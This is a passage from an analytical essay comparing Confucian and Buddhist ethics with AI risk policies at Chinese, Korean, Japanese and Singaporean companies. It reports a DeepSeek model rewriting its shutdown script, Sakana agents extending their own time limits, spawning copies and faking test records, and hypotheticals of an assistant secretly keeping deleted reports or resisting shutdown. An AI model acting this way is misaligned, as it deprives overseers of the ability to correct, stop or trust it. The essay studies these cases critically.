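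Song also appeals to the *I Ching*, which its translator Richard Wilhelm read as teaching that every situation has a way out. Extinction would be an exception. She could still be right that people raised on these ideas feel calmer, but that would not show that their calm is justified.

### Roles for robots

Confucius says that a gentleman is not a vessel (*Analects* 2.12), meaning roughly that he is not a tool with a fixed use. Bongrae Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024) treats this as a serious challenge to Confucian AI, because a programmer cannot install virtue if it grows through practice in relationships. Seok proposes that developers rely less on programmed rules, which conflict in dilemmas and cannot cover every exception, and instead give a system a role and let it learn what that role requires. Seok criticizes chatbots for treating every user as an anonymous stranger,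 whereas a Confucian system would learn what a friend, an adviser or a companion owes to one particular person. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) explored a similar role-based approach, together with small experiments on robots.

Companies have since built part of this, without drawing on Confucian ideas, by giving assistants a memory of their users. An assistant that has learned to be someone's friend can deepen that person's dependence on it. In a Confucian friendship both sides have duties, but a user has none toward a chatbot, and the chatbot is controlled by a company outside the friendship. Seok reports a related objection from the philosopher Sor-hoon Tan, who thinks machines will replace the human contact through which people become virtuous. Partiality is another problem. The son in the *Analects* conceals his father's theft, and an assistant equally loyal to its user would conceal the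 user's wrongdoing.

Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* summarises a proposal by the philosophers Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler to treat robots as "rites bearers", which have role obligations instead of rights. As Seok explains it, they argue that rights set people and machines against each other, while rites encourage teamwork. But rights matter most when teamwork has broken down. If a robot could be wronged, its own obligations would do little to protect it.

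JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, does write rules, though she means them to express virtues. Her robot must:

1. Fulfil its assigned role before anything else.
2. Avoid doing to people what they would least want, if it has other options.
3. Speak and act in a trustworthy way.
4. Judge each situation flexibly.
5. Be humble.
6. Respect its task and the people it talks to.
7. Help people to improve morally, where the first two rules allow it, and refuse to help with evil projects.

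The first rule is a safety measure. Liu thinks a potentially very powerful machine should be confined to a job, and she cites Confucius's advice not to meddle in the business of an office one doesn't hold. A care robot would therefore have no say in whether a patient's life is worth continuing. A regulator could adopt this clear limit on machine autonomy.

Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Her robot diverts the trolley if it is the driver or a railway worker, but not if it is a passer-by. It never pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. More generally, she wants machines to choose inaction when acting and not acting would both cause harm.

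Putting the role first has a weakness: it lets whoever defines the role make the moral decision in advance. Liu says that a self-driving car should protect its driver even when swerving into a tree would save a school bus. But a human driver also has duties to other people on the road, and a manufacturer that defines the car's role as protecting the customer leaves those duties out.

Liu leaves out filial piety, the best-known Confucian virtue, because a robot devoted exclusively to its designer could be very dangerous. She is right, and the omission shows how freely a modern Confucian can edit the tradition.

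### Legalism and the Confucian counsellor

Legalism is the usual English name for the ideas of several Chinese thinkers of the fourth and third centuries BCE, chiefly Shang Yang and Han Fei. They advised rulers not to depend on anybody's virtue. They argued that because people respond to reward and punishment, a ruler should publish clear laws, enforce them strictly and check each official's work against the duties of his post. In the state of Qin, Shang Yang held households responsible for one another's crimes and rewarded informers. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE and collapsed about fifteen years later, and Confucians have cited Qin as a warning ever since.

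Han Fei tells of a marquis who fell asleep drunk. The keeper of his hat saw that he was cold and covered him with a robe. When the marquis woke, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his. Under Liu's first rule alone, the keeper of the hat would also be in the wrong. The other rules on her list, especially the duty to refuse, are what make her robot Confucian.

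In the conference abstract *The Confucian Counsellor*, Dellios and Ferguson (2024) use the old quarrel between Confucians and Legalists to criticise surveillance. They object to AI "with Legalist characteristics", by which they mean systems that governments, such as China's, use to engineer society and "harmonize" it artificially. They would replace these systems with a virtual counsellor that advises those who govern and draws on the *Analects*, where rulers lead through relationships and education. They think such a counsellor could prevent authoritarians from capturing AI.

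It is hard to see how an AI counsellor could restrain a government that can retrain or replace it when it gives unwelcome advice. Chinese history isn't encouraging either, since many emperors honoured Confucian scholars while governing by Legalist methods. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* describes this as Qin-style government in Confucian disguise. Its main example is Wang Anshi, an eleventh-century chancellor who presented a scheme of nearly compulsory state loans as help for the poor. The loans drove many peasants into debt.

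The same report offers a more practical test based on how much a government needs to know. Qin officials standardised everything from measurements to the width of axles, so that little could escape their notice. Confucians preferred the "well-field" system, in which eight families each farmed a plot and together worked a ninth for their lord. The lord took the ninth plot's harvest and needed no information about the other eight. The modern equivalent would be AI that runs on "small data", which stays within local communities.

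Historians doubt that the well-field system ever worked so neatly, and a clan that knows everything about its members can be as intrusive as a government ministry. Still, an auditor can check what data a system collects and who receives them, but cannot check a promise of benevolence. This test applies to surveillance and would not reveal whether people were losing control of a system.

### Suffering and care

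In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020) and later essays, Soraj Hongladarom argues that all sentient beings want to avoid pain, that an action is good if it leads away from suffering, and that uses of AI have to meet the same standard. Facial recognition, for example, would be acceptable only if someone could show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being for more than just the people who use it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, which none of the four countries' general AI laws or frameworks does.

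The standard is hard to apply. A police force will say that cameras prevent the suffering of future crime victims, while its critics will point to the suffering of everyone who has to live under observation. Buddhism provides no common scale for comparing the two.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues argue that widening an agent's care also widens its intelligence, because an agent that cares about more has to keep track of more. They measure an agent by its "cognitive light cone", the stretch of space and time over which it can pursue goals. A bacterium's is tiny, while a person can work for the benefit of unborn grandchildren. They recommend as a design principle the bodhisattva's vow to free all sentient beings from suffering, which is a goal without limits. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues build on this work in *Contemplative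 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and conclude that "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous".

The argument supports only half of that conclusion. Someone who wants to relieve suffering everywhere does need a great deal of intelligence, but intelligence on that scale doesn't require compassion. A general who plans the conquest of a continent over twenty years also has a very wide light cone. This gap is easy to miss because "care" means concern for any goal in the technical sense but kindness in the Buddhist sense.

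### Contemplative AI

Laukkonen and colleagues expect outside controls to weaken as AI becomes more capable, and to fail once it surpasses humanity's collective intelligence. They therefore want to build good conduct into the system's understanding of the world. Zeng Yi has a similar hope for machine empathy, though he keeps external red lines as well. Laukkonen's team rely on four principles:

- *Mindfulness.* The system watches its own reasoning for biases and for subgoals that nobody gave it.
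- *Emptiness.* It treats every goal and belief as provisional, because nothing has a fixed essence.
- *Non-duality.* It doesn't regard itself as fundamentally separate from people and their environment.
- *Boundless care.* It treats any being's suffering as a sign that it is itself misaligned.

Emptiness is meant to prevent an AI from pursuing one goal whatever the cost. The team express it as a change to the ordinary rule for updating beliefs. In simplified form:

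q(s) ∝ p(o|s) × p(s)ᵅ

Here q(s) is how strongly the system believes in a state s after making an observation o, p(s) is how likely s seemed beforehand, p(o|s) is how likely o is if s is true, and α is how much weight the system gives its earlier beliefs. Suppose an assistant puts the odds that a request is legitimate at nine to one, then sees something three times as likely if the request is not legitimate. With α = 1, which is the ordinary Bayes' rule, the odds fall to three to one in favour. With α = ½, the prior odds count as only three to one, so the same evidence leaves the assistant undecided.

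The team want such an AI to hold its goals as lightly as its beliefs, and one of those goals is presumably not to hurt people. This would make the AI easier to correct, but a patient manipulator could also argue it out of that goal. Boundless care is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if the AI makes an exception for it and holds it firmly. Buddhists have long known of the problem. Nāgārjuna, the Indian philosopher most closely associated with emptiness, warned that a person who misunderstands it comes to ruin, like someone who picks up a snake the wrong way.

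The team describe three ways to build the principles into a model. Developers could design them into its architecture, train it on a written charter, or reward it for reasoning that shows the four qualities. The last two methods could teach a model to sound contemplative without changing how it behaves, a risk the team acknowledge for the charter.

The researchers tested only a much simpler method, adding instructions to a prompt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests likely to draw harmful answers. They ran each prompt once unchanged and once with each of six sets of instructions. A second call to GPT-4o then scored the answers out of 100.

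| Instructions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles together | 74.7 |

Every difference from the unchanged prompt was statistically significant except the one for emptiness. This is awkward because emptiness is the principle meant to stop runaway goals. "Prior relaxation", which expresses much the same idea in neuroscience terms, did about four points better, though that difference could be due to chance.

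The scoring makes the gains hard to interpret. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, which the contemplative instructions more or less prescribe, made up 40% of the score. A 38-point rise in those three ratings would produce the whole 15-point gain even if harmfulness did not change. Without extra instructions, the model refused a request for help with cheating in a test in one short sentence. With the instructions on care, it also refused, but expressed sympathy and suggested ways to study, which is kinder but not obviously safer. A fairer comparison would include equally long instructions to think about harm, with no Buddhist content.

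The team also report more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The effect size was above 7, which means the results with and without the instructions hardly overlapped. But a model that has just read that self and other are not separate will naturally cooperate. It would be more useful to know what it does when its opponent keeps betraying it or a user gives it the opposite instructions.

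Later work has not settled the matter. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) describe software for running such tests on many models and benchmarks, beginning with mental health. They warn that a new model can make earlier findings obsolete almost immediately. Their software can already reproduce other researchers' results, but they were still developing the part that tests contemplative prompts and had no results from it.

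Supporters of the approach also appeal to history. According to *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, a workshop report, contemplative practice has served as a sort of "alignment algorithm" for people for thousands of years. The results have been mixed, since Zen teachings have also been applied to combat and war. The Zen master Takuan (1573–1645) told a swordsman that the sword, the man who holds it and the man it strikes are all empty. During Japan's wars of the 1930s and 1940s, several Zen leaders used the teaching of no-self to praise soldiers who obeyed without a thought for themselves.

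### A harmful order and a threat of shutdown

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI assistant to manage its records. Before an inspection, a manager tells it to delete reports that a type of infusion pump has been overdosing patients. The assistant judges that deleting them would harm patients. The manager says that if it refuses, he will shut it down and install one that obeys. The table sets out three possible responses and marks the steps that go beyond what the authors argue.

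| | Confucian remonstrance | Buddhist no-self | Plain obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it delete the reports? | No. Liu's seventh rule tells it to refuse | No. For Laukkonen and colleagues, relieving suffering comes first | Yes |
| What does it tell the manager? | That the order is wrong. Liu interprets loyalty as giving counsel | Inference: the same, without fear for itself | That it has finished |
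| Does it accept shutdown? | Inference: probably, as a minister accepts dismissal | Inference: it has no self to protect, but it does have patients to protect | Yes |

In Confucian thought, people have a duty of remonstrance (*jian*), which means telling a superior when he is wrong. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether a good son simply obeys his father. Confucius indignantly replies that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong. The official Hai Rui is said to have bought his coffin before he sent the emperor a critical memorial in the 1560s.

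According to the *Book of Rites*, a minister who has objected three times without success should leave. The assistant can't leave, but it can let the manager switch it off. That keeps it under human control but doesn't help the patients, because its replacement will delete the reports. Remonstrance therefore works only if someone other than the manager hears the objection. Chinese dynasties had a censorate, a body of officials whose job included criticising the government. A hospital could similarly send a record of every refusal to an inspector whom the manager doesn't control.

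A Confucian might also draw the more dangerous conclusion that robots may sometimes turn against their superiors. Mencius told a king that ministers from the royal family should depose a ruler who makes grave mistakes and ignores repeated objections, while other ministers should leave. Liu says that suitably designed robots could conceivably join an uprising against injustice, because people may find radical injustice worse than physical harm. A machine built that way would decide for itself when its superiors had lost the right to control it. Liu still treats obedience as an open question, and Liu's *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project* asked the public whether robots should obey orders that violate moral principles.

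Laukkonen and colleagues draw on the Buddhist idea of no-self to argue that an AI with no permanent self has nothing for which to preserve power. By extension, it would have no selfish reason to resist shutdown. But it could still resist because it cannot finish its work once someone has turned it off. Boundless care might even strengthen this motive in an assistant that keeps reports for patients, since the patients would still need someone to do that work.

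Some Mahayana Buddhist scriptures also permit deception, or even killing, for a compassionate purpose. In the *Lotus Sutra*, a father gets his children out of a burning house by promising them carts that aren't there. In another text, a ship's captain, the Buddha in an earlier life, kills a robber to save five hundred passengers. An assistant that learned from these stories might pretend to delete the reports and hide a copy, which would help the patients in this case. But nobody could rely on a system that lies to its managers whenever it thinks it knows better, and its judgement might be wrong the next time.

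The obedient assistant is the easiest to predict and stop, but it behaves only as well as its manager tells it to. Obedience also raises the question of which human is in control. The hospital's owners, its patients and the inspector might all want the reports kept, but the assistant obeys the person giving the order.

The manager demands that the assistant obey him and that it let him turn it off, and a developer can treat these demands separately. The assistant could refuse to delete anything, say so openly, record its refusal and not resist being shut down. A Confucian could see this as remonstrance followed by resignation, and a Buddhist as avoiding harm without clinging to existence. An engineer might support this approach because nobody can yet tell reliably when a machine's moral judgement deserves trust. The ancient minister was one man, but thousands of copies of the assistant might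 refuse on the same day, and a mistake in their judgement could stop a whole hospital system.

### Disagreements within the traditions

Confucians disagree about how far obedience should go. The *Book of Rites* says that a minister should leave after three failed objections, but that a son whose objections fail three times must follow his father, weeping. Xunzi held that people should follow what is right rather than their father, and the Way rather than their ruler. Under the empire, orthodox scholars made the ruler's authority over his subjects one of three basic bonds, which left less room for Mencius's remarks about deposing kings.

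Buddhists disagree about hierarchy too. In 404 the Chinese monk Huiyuan argued that monks need not bow to a king, because they had left the world he ruled. In later centuries, Chinese and Japanese rulers licensed monasteries and expected them to pray for the state, and most monks complied.

Thinkers in both traditions disagree among themselves even more about the status of machines. Among Confucians, Liu would accept robots as artificial moral agents but doesn't think they should owe filial piety to their makers or owners. Kim and Strudler would give robots obligations, while Sor-hoon Tan doubts that robots can have real relationships. Zeng Yi expects future AI to be alive.

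Many Buddhists tie moral concern to the capacity to suffer, which would exclude a machine that feels nothing. But in the eighth century the Chinese monk Zhanran taught that even grass and stones have buddha-nature, and in Japan today Deguchi would welcome machines as fellows. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine an AI that does not see itself as the property of any company or state. Such an AI would be a problem for anyone trying to own or control it, including all four governments.

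A ministry could therefore cite the Confucian classics accurately whether it wanted machines to obey or to refuse bad orders. It could quote Xunzi in support of refusal, or support obedience with a saying of Confucius that Liu takes from the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle: keeping to one's post is better than guarding the Way.

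## What AI companies in the four countries say about risk

Several AI companies in the four countries have begun to explain in public how they decide whether to sell a finished model, hold it back or let anyone download it. They almost never mention Confucius or the Buddha. Their rules are still a fair place to look for the influence of tradition, because a founder with strong convictions can change a company's rules much faster than a minister can change a law.

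### DeepSeek's rules for releasing a model

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that lets anyone download its models, published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on 3 December 2026. In 2025, Chang and Hsiao had reported in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation* that the company assessed its models for such dangers but kept the results to itself. The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains that loss of control means people losing the ability to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down.

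For each danger, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out the three possible results:

- *L1.* The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish it after an ordinary safety assessment.
- *L2.* It equals or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also check it against red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee.
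- *L3.* It equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish it only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

DeepSeek tests a model without its online safety filters before publishing it, because the filters stay on the company's servers and people who download the model do not receive them. It recently commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off.

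The scheme's weakness is that its levels are relative. If a rival publishes a model that is very good at designing pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model counts as L1 for that danger and does not go to the committee. The least careful company therefore sets the standard for the rest. DeepSeek could correctly reply that holding back a model does little good when people can already download a more dangerous one, but then safety depends on the first company to publish such a model.

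Most of the policy's vocabulary seems to come from the EU. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four dangers, adding radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. The code and DeepSeek's policy both distinguish between what a model can do, what it tends to do and what resources it can reach. DeepSeek draws on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its red lines. The committee's minimum of seven members matches a 2023 Chinese regulation on research ethics. These sources account for the policy well enough that no philosophical tradition is needed to explain it.

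### Speeding up in order to feel the danger

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, thinks Chinese developers may not yet be able to perceive the risks that American companies report. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes him suggesting that they "may need to speed up their pace" until they can. He also wants to balance AI development with risk management. His suggestion is odd as safety advice, because people usually study a danger to recognise it before they reach it. DeepSeek's shutdown tests two months later also suggest that one of the risks was already present in China.

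Xu's reasons were patriotic and commercial. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment that faster development would require, though he said it could not meet existing demand. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he also said that China must become self-sufficient in chips, and that all entrepreneurs wished for China and the United States to coexist peacefully and for both governments to leave the market alone. These wishes sound a little like an appeal to harmony, but any exporter under sanctions would share them.

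Xu said that AI should at least do good and not evil, according to IT Home's report of a transcript that Huawei published in October. The Chinese wording, *wei shan*, recalls Wang Yangming's definition of moral practice as doing good and removing evil, but it is about as close to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Xu did not attach any rule to the statement.

Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, associates Liang with "restraint", which consists in passing up short-term gains to pursue an ultimate goal in AI. DeepSeek elsewhere gives that goal as AGI. The restraint could suggest a traditional outlook, since overcoming selfishness is part of one of Confucius's definitions of ren, but it would make a company more single-minded about building powerful systems. Liang does acknowledge risks. He co-wrote a paper that calls the behaviour of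 AI agents potentially "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

Other Chinese companies discuss self-improving AI casually. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That could explain their tone, since self-training AI is less frightening if you expect it to level off near human ability. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, thinks China is further along with self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers use different terms for it. Comparing only vocabulary would therefore suggest a difference between countries whose engineers are doing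 much the same work.

Outsiders help to spread the idea that China is calm about AI risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom, IT Home reports. He was arguing against calls for a slowdown, which would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Within three months of his remark, *Qiushi* had printed its essay on human survival and DeepSeek had published its policy.

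### Promises and training data

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and research the safety of advanced systems. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that these commitments closely followed those that a mostly Western group of companies, which also included Zhipu, had made in Seoul that May. The Chinese text sets no thresholds at which a company would have to stop.

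In October 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, removed cybersecurity-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and simulated practice tasks before publishing the model's weights. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds Moonshot's account unusually frank for a model launch.

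Moonshot's reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills is real but modest. The previous model scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model scored 48 points higher and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the cuts, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. A model that writes good code will find many flaws in other people's code even if nobody has taught it to attack.

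Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Like DeepSeek, it judges a release by what it adds to the tools already available. Moonshot didn't cite the Buddhist duty to avoid harm, though that duty could support the same decision. The Chinese government may have been a more immediate influence. Internetua also reports that a week earlier the government had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI, and putting weights online in effect exports them to everyone.

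Tencent followed in November with Hy4. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, says the company limited the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce misuse. It kept defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws, and left out instructions for breaking into systems. Tencent cited the risk from advanced cyber and biological abilities, in wording an American laboratory could also have used.

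A month before, Tencent had disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had unexpectedly looked for information on Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba, while browsing the web. According to Internetua, Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised to control and monitor its agents' internet access more closely.

### Naver's vanishing loss of control

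Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, offers the clearest test of whether tradition or business shapes a company's view of risk, because it has published two versions of its safety framework. The first, from June 2024, named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks. In a subheading of its press release, NAVER (2024) described loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The company promised to re-examine its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their abilities had grown sixfold. Naver probably borrowed this approach, since Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had used three months and a fourfold increase in effective computing power. In its Korean text, Naver says it was following global trends.

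By July 2026, NAVER had dropped loss of control from its safety framework. *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) builds only on the misuse half of the earlier document. It lists three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. It considers each of these for users, for other members of society and for the wider market of AI services. Services in areas that the AI Basic Act calls high-impact get the strictest treatment. NAVER promises to look at new risks as its agents begin to act for users, but the framework has no category for an agent that resists its operators. The revision came out in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, when companies elsewhere were becoming more worried about agents resisting their operators.

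Naver's business changed between 2024 and 2026, while Korean philosophy did not. In 2024 Naver presented itself as one of the few companies that had built a very large model. By 2026 it was combining its own models with other companies' in shopping and search, and it describes AI throughout as a "daily tool". Such a company will worry more about a misleading shopping agent than about human extinction. That may be a mistake, since a service built on another company's model inherits that model's faults.

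Both versions mention cultural diversity, the second more vaguely. The Korean text of 2024 asks developers to consider diversity "harmoniously" (*johwaropge*) alongside the value of AI for people. In the English translation, the two "must go hand in hand". The translation therefore serves as a substitution test, since it drops the word for harmony without changing any duty.

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, argued in May 2024 that if people everywhere depend on the answers of a few AI systems, those systems will greatly influence the future. He therefore wanted many models that understand their own regions, partly so that children could acquire a proper sense of history (Asia Business Daily, *Naver's Lee Hae-jin*, 2024). This is a reasonable worry about personal autonomy, and Confucians who value differences within harmony could share it. It is also a sales pitch, because Naver sells "sovereign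 AI", meaning models that a country can call its own, and it announced its safety framework under that heading.

Local culture has had some practical effect on testing. In 2023 Naver researchers published a set of examples of Korean social prejudice, including prejudice based on a person's home region, which an American test would miss. In 2025 Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, released a family of safety filters that it had trained on Korean material for similar reasons. As in Singapore, culture influences what counts as an insult but has no evident bearing on whether a model can be stopped.

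Kakao's principles are older, dating from its algorithm ethics charter of 2018. The charter opens with a promise to work within "the ethics of our society" and to seek the benefit and happiness of humankind. That phrase could include Confucian ethics, but the articles that follow concern discrimination, training data, explanation and the independence of algorithms, which means that nobody may tamper with an algorithm for their own ends. Kakao was evidently worried about people interfering with algorithms, and the charter does not address the loss of human control over them.

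### SoftBank's superintelligence and Sakana's experiments

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, talks about superintelligence more than almost any other executive in the four countries. In 2024 he predicted an AI ten thousand times as intelligent as a human within about ten years, and told shareholders he thought he had been born to bring it about. A year later he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for it. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors and controls the chip designer Arm, so he is predicting advances in a technology in which his company has invested heavily.

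Some of Son's language could be called Buddhist. He has distinguished mere intelligence from a higher kind that includes compassion, and in its long-standing motto, SoftBank promises happiness for everyone through the information revolution. A more compassionate machine might be safer, as Zeng Yi and Laukkonen's team also hope. They propose ways to build one, but Son has not said what SoftBank would do if a company it funds produced a superintelligence without compassion, nor has he made any investment conditional on the answer.

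Sakana AI, a developer in Tokyo, has said much less about superintelligence but produced much better evidence about control. Two former Google researchers and a former Japanese diplomat founded it in 2023. *Sakana* means "fish", and the company compares its approach to a school of fish, in which many simple creatures form a coherent whole. The company explains this approach in terms of evolution and collective behaviour, which biologists everywhere study, though a reader could also find the Buddhist idea of dependent arising in it.

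In 2024 Sakana built The AI Scientist, a system that designs and runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it kept starting new copies of itself. The following year Sakana and university researchers built an agent that improves its own programming. Its score on a standard coding test rose from 20% to 50%, but it also faked records of tests it had not run. When the researchers tried to train this out, the agent sometimes removed the markers they were using to detect the faking.

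The company reported all this itself, including the agent's cheating, and recommended isolating such systems, supervising them and recording every change, which are standard safety engineering measures. This response is some evidence against the idea that Japanese developers tend to treat machines as partners, since a laboratory with a nature-loving name would be a likely place to find that attitude.

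### A bank in Singapore

DBS, the largest bank in South-East Asia, said in 2025 that it was running more than 1,500 AI models. Under its PURE test, uses of data and AI should be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. "Respectful" might fit Confucian ethics, but "unsurprising" is the most interesting criterion because a legal use of data can still surprise a customer. The bank is concerned with its customers' trust, which it needs more than a software company does. The four criteria do not cover an AI system that its operators can no longer stop.

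A communitarian ethic doesn't seem to have slowed the bank's adoption of AI either. In early 2025 its then chief executive, Piyush Gupta, expected AI to reduce its contract and temporary staff by about 4,000 over three years, with no cuts to permanent jobs. Lo's account of Confucian bosses who protect workers from automation would have to allow for cases like this, at least outside China.

### Harmony as a brand

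Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, which runs on phones, watches and cars, is the best-known AI-era product with "harmony" in its name. Huawei launched it in 2019, soon after American sanctions threatened the company's access to Google's Android. "Harmony" was the name for foreigners and isn't a translation of the Chinese name, Hongmeng, which refers to the formless state before heaven and earth separated. Hongmeng is also a sage in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* who advises people to do nothing. The Chinese name suited a company that wanted to show China making a fresh start without American software.

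Other companies choose names just as freely. Moonshot's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Baidu's language model is called Wenxin in Chinese, after a classic of literary criticism from around 500 CE, and ERNIE abroad, following a fashion among AI researchers for naming models after *Sesame Street* characters. Neither name indicates Baidu's policy on loss of control.

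A brand name is the weakest way a tradition can influence a company, weaker even than the wording of a preamble, because it doesn't describe a risk or assign a duty. At most it shows what marketing departments think customers like. Renaming Huawei's system wouldn't change the work of an engineer responsible for shutting down a faulty agent.

### Similar businesses, similar fears

In the cases here, a company's attitude to loss of control broadly depends more on its line of business than on its country. This may be because companies that compete for the same customers and build models by the same methods come to describe risk in similar ways, whatever their traditions.

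| Business | Companies | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing large models | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent | DeepSeek tests for it; the limits that Moonshot and Tencent set on training mainly concern misuse |
| Research on self-improving systems | Sakana AI | Reports cases from its own experiments |
| Services for the public | Naver since 2026, Kakao, DBS | Missing from their main principles |
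| Chips or investment | Huawei, SoftBank | Leaders acknowledge risk in general terms and want faster progress |

With only nine companies, it is easy to sort them into groups that fit a theory once their positions are known. Two comparisons are more convincing. The first is between Huawei and DeepSeek, which share the same national traditions and government. Huawei's Xu wants Chinese developers to speed up until they feel the risks, while DeepSeek has set conditions for publishing its most capable models. The second is between Naver's earlier and later positions, because it dropped loss of control from the risks it names when its business changed.

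AI developers in the four countries share training methods as well as customers. They all reward models for finishing tasks, and a model trained this way can learn to treat a time limit or a shutdown script as an obstacle. Sakana saw something like this in 2024, and Concordia AI saw it in a DeepSeek model in 2026. The two companies describe the danger in similar terms partly because they are describing the same behaviour.

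A defender of the cultural claim can object that companies write these documents for foreign customers and regulators, so they leave out whatever those readers would find strange, and that their managers may think quite differently in private. Liang's leaked remarks are slight evidence against this objection, since they were about AGI and money.

Companies agree about the danger but not about what to do. Liu Xiaojie compares DeepSeek's policy with recent decisions in the United States, where OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. DeepSeek describes gates before a model's release but not before its training, so they would not stop a system that caused trouble while still inside the company, helping to build its successor. A developer trying to catch up has less reason to pause than one in the lead, and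 Xu made a similar point about Chinese companies in general without appealing to any tradition.

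## Surveys and experiments on culture and attitudes to AI

Surveys and experiments reach ordinary people in the four countries directly, so they could detect a tradition that is strong among the public but leaves little trace in what companies and ministries publish. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese and American respondents want different things from AI. It is much harder to show that culture is the cause, and international polls suggest that wealth, age and experience with the technology matter at least as much.

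### Independent and interdependent selves

The most direct test is by Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. Most of the team worked at Stanford University. They started from a theory that one of them, the psychologist Hazel Rose Markus, had developed with Shinobu Kitayama around 1990. The theory describes two ways in which people understand themselves:

- In the *independent* model, a person is separate from the surroundings, acts on inner goals and changes the environment to suit them.
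- In the *interdependent* model, a person is connected to other people and to the physical world, and adjusts to what the situation demands.

Ge and colleagues note that scholars have traced the interdependent model to philosophical traditions that see people as closely tied to others and as part of nature. The model therefore closely resembles the relational self. But psychologists use it to describe how people think on average, and someone can think this way without having read the *Analects*.

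Because an AI system is part of a person's environment, the theory predicts that people who see the environment as a background for their own actions will want to control AI and keep it unobtrusive. It also predicts that people who expect the environment to shape them will care more about connecting with AI and mind less if it influences them.

The team first checked whether the groups differed in the way the theory assumes. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people seven pictures in which the sizes of arrows showed how much a person influences the environment and how much the environment influences the person. On a scale where 7 meant the person has more influence, the European Americans' ideal averaged 4.47 and the Chinese participants' 3.62. African Americans, whom earlier research had found to combine both models, averaged 4.20. All three averages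 are close to the middle of the scale.

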